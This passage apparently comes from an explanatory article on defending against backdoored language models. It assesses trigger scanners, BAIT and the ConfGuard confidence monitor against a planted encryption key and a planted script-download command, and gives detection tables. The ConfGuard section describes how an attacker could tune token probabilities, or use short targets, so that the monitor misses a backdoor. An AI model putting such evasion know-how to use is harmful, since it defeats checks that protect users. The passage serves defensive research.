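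With only four clean adapters, the absence of false alarms is even weaker evidence of a low false-positive rate than it is for the Bullwinkel scanner. By the same formula, the rate could be as high as 53%, and Lelle also set the thresholds on those four adapters.

### Would the scanner find the Gemini Nano key?

The scanner would probably miss the backdoor in a model like the one in the Gemini Nano experiment, although its first step might well print the key. This is an inference from how the scanner and the backdoor work, because nobody has published a scan of such a model.

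A fifth of the Gemini Nano training data consisted of copies of a single request and its response. If the model leaked requests in proportion to their share of the data, about 100 of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger, and many would continue with the planted function. This estimate depends on whether the training program computed the loss on requests as well as responses, which Lin and colleagues don't say. An attacker who publishes a model could make requests leak less by leaving them out of the loss.

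The scanner's later steps are poorly suited to finding this backdoor. The scanner deletes exact duplicates, so it would reduce 100 copies of the same request and response to one. The DEPLOYMENT trigger survives this step because a different message follows it each time. The request is also about 30 tokens long, while the scanner's longest candidate is ten tokens. When Lin and colleagues reworded only the opening of the request, the model stopped producing the key, so a third of the request would be unlikely to produce it.

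Longer candidates would not solve the problem. The scanner puts each candidate in front of another prompt, but the Gemini Nano trigger was the entire prompt, and in training it was never followed by a question about France. The attention score would mean little, because it measures how a separate prompt attends to the trigger. Comparing answers would also be misleading, because a clean model that receives a full request for encryption code before each of 24 questions might write similar code every time. Hughes and colleagues make the related criticism that the method assumes one fixed phrase in front of every prompt.

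BAIT would probably fail for different reasons. The planted response has the same format as the clean answers, so its opening tokens can lead to many different programs. BAIT would also reach the 20-token limit in the import lines, well before the key.

Small changes could make both methods more useful for finding a planted key. A defender could search the 510 outputs, before deleting duplicates, for any long random string that occurs more than once. A clean model might generate keys, but it is unlikely to generate the same 16 random characters twice. For a test closer to BAIT, the defender could give the model various requests for encryption code, supply the start of each answer up to the key's opening quotation mark, and check whether the model continues with the same characters every time. The defender doesn't need to know the key for either test, but would need to suspect that one exists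 to try the second.

### Stopping the output as it appears

A defender can also wait until someone sends the trigger. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that watches the probability of each token as the model generates it. A planted target appears in training far more often than any ordinary response. In the paper's example, with 10,000 examples, 10% poison and three passes, the target appears 3,000 times in training and each clean response appears three times. The model therefore gives each token of the target a probability near 1, whereas in ordinary text several continuations are often plausible.

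ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens whose probability is above 0.99. Any other token resets the count to zero, and the monitor stops the output when the count reaches ten. Wang and colleagues tested it on three open models with greedy decoding, using five ways of triggering a command that downloads and runs a script. The table gives averages over the five triggering methods.

| Model | Questions about social situations: detected / false alarms | Chat: detected / false alarms | Common-sense questions: detected / false alarms |
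|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The detection rates count only responses that contained the whole target. The monitor adds almost no computation because the program already computes the probabilities. It raised the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds and used no extra memory. With CleanGen, a defence that checks tokens against a second model, the average was 13.12 seconds.

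Even a small false alarm rate is a problem when triggers are rare. If one chat request in 10,000 contains a trigger, a false alarm rate of 5.3% means about 530 harmless answers are stopped for every attack caught. The rate could be higher for longer answers. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens, and a 500-token program has many more places where ten confident tokens could occur in a row.

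An attacker who publishes a model could also avoid the monitor by stopping training when the model gives each token of a key a probability of about 0.95. Greedy decoding would still return the key every time, and sampling would return an eight-token key about two times in three, but no token would add to the monitor's count. The Gemini Nano model that returned the full 100-character key had a perplexity of 1.04, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.96, so ConfGuard might have missed the key. Very short targets, such as the delete command that Syros and colleagues planted, can also end before the count reaches ten.

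### Licences and other harmless memorised text

A model can be just as confident about text that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,000 clean examples from the training data. False alarms averaged between 0.6% and 9.0%, depending on the dataset and the target, though the rate reached 32% in one configuration. They conclude that memorisation of ordinary training data doesn't affect the monitor.

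That conclusion doesn't cover text that a model has seen thousands of times. Each clean example in this test occurred once per pass, whereas a common software licence appears in a huge number of code repositories. Wang and colleagues' explanation of why planted targets stand out implies that a model should write such a licence with the same steady confidence. They suggest that Qwen had a high false-alarm rate on common-sense questions because its developers had already trained it on that dataset or a similar one. ConfGuard would therefore probably stop a model that was correctly reciting a licence, a famous speech or a clause of the US Constitution.

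Code could also cause false alarms, because import lines and other boilerplate are highly predictable. None of the three test datasets consists of programming tasks, so the false-alarm rate for a coding assistant is unknown. It may be too high for the monitor to stop the output automatically, in which case a warning to the user might be more practical.

A second check could separate most harmless text from planted text. When the monitor flags a passage, the developer could run it through the base model from before the suspect fine-tuning. The base model should also assign high probability to the text of a licence, but not to a random key absent from its training data. This would take far less computation than running both models all the time, because the base model would process only flagged passages. The check wouldn't help if the base model already contained the key.
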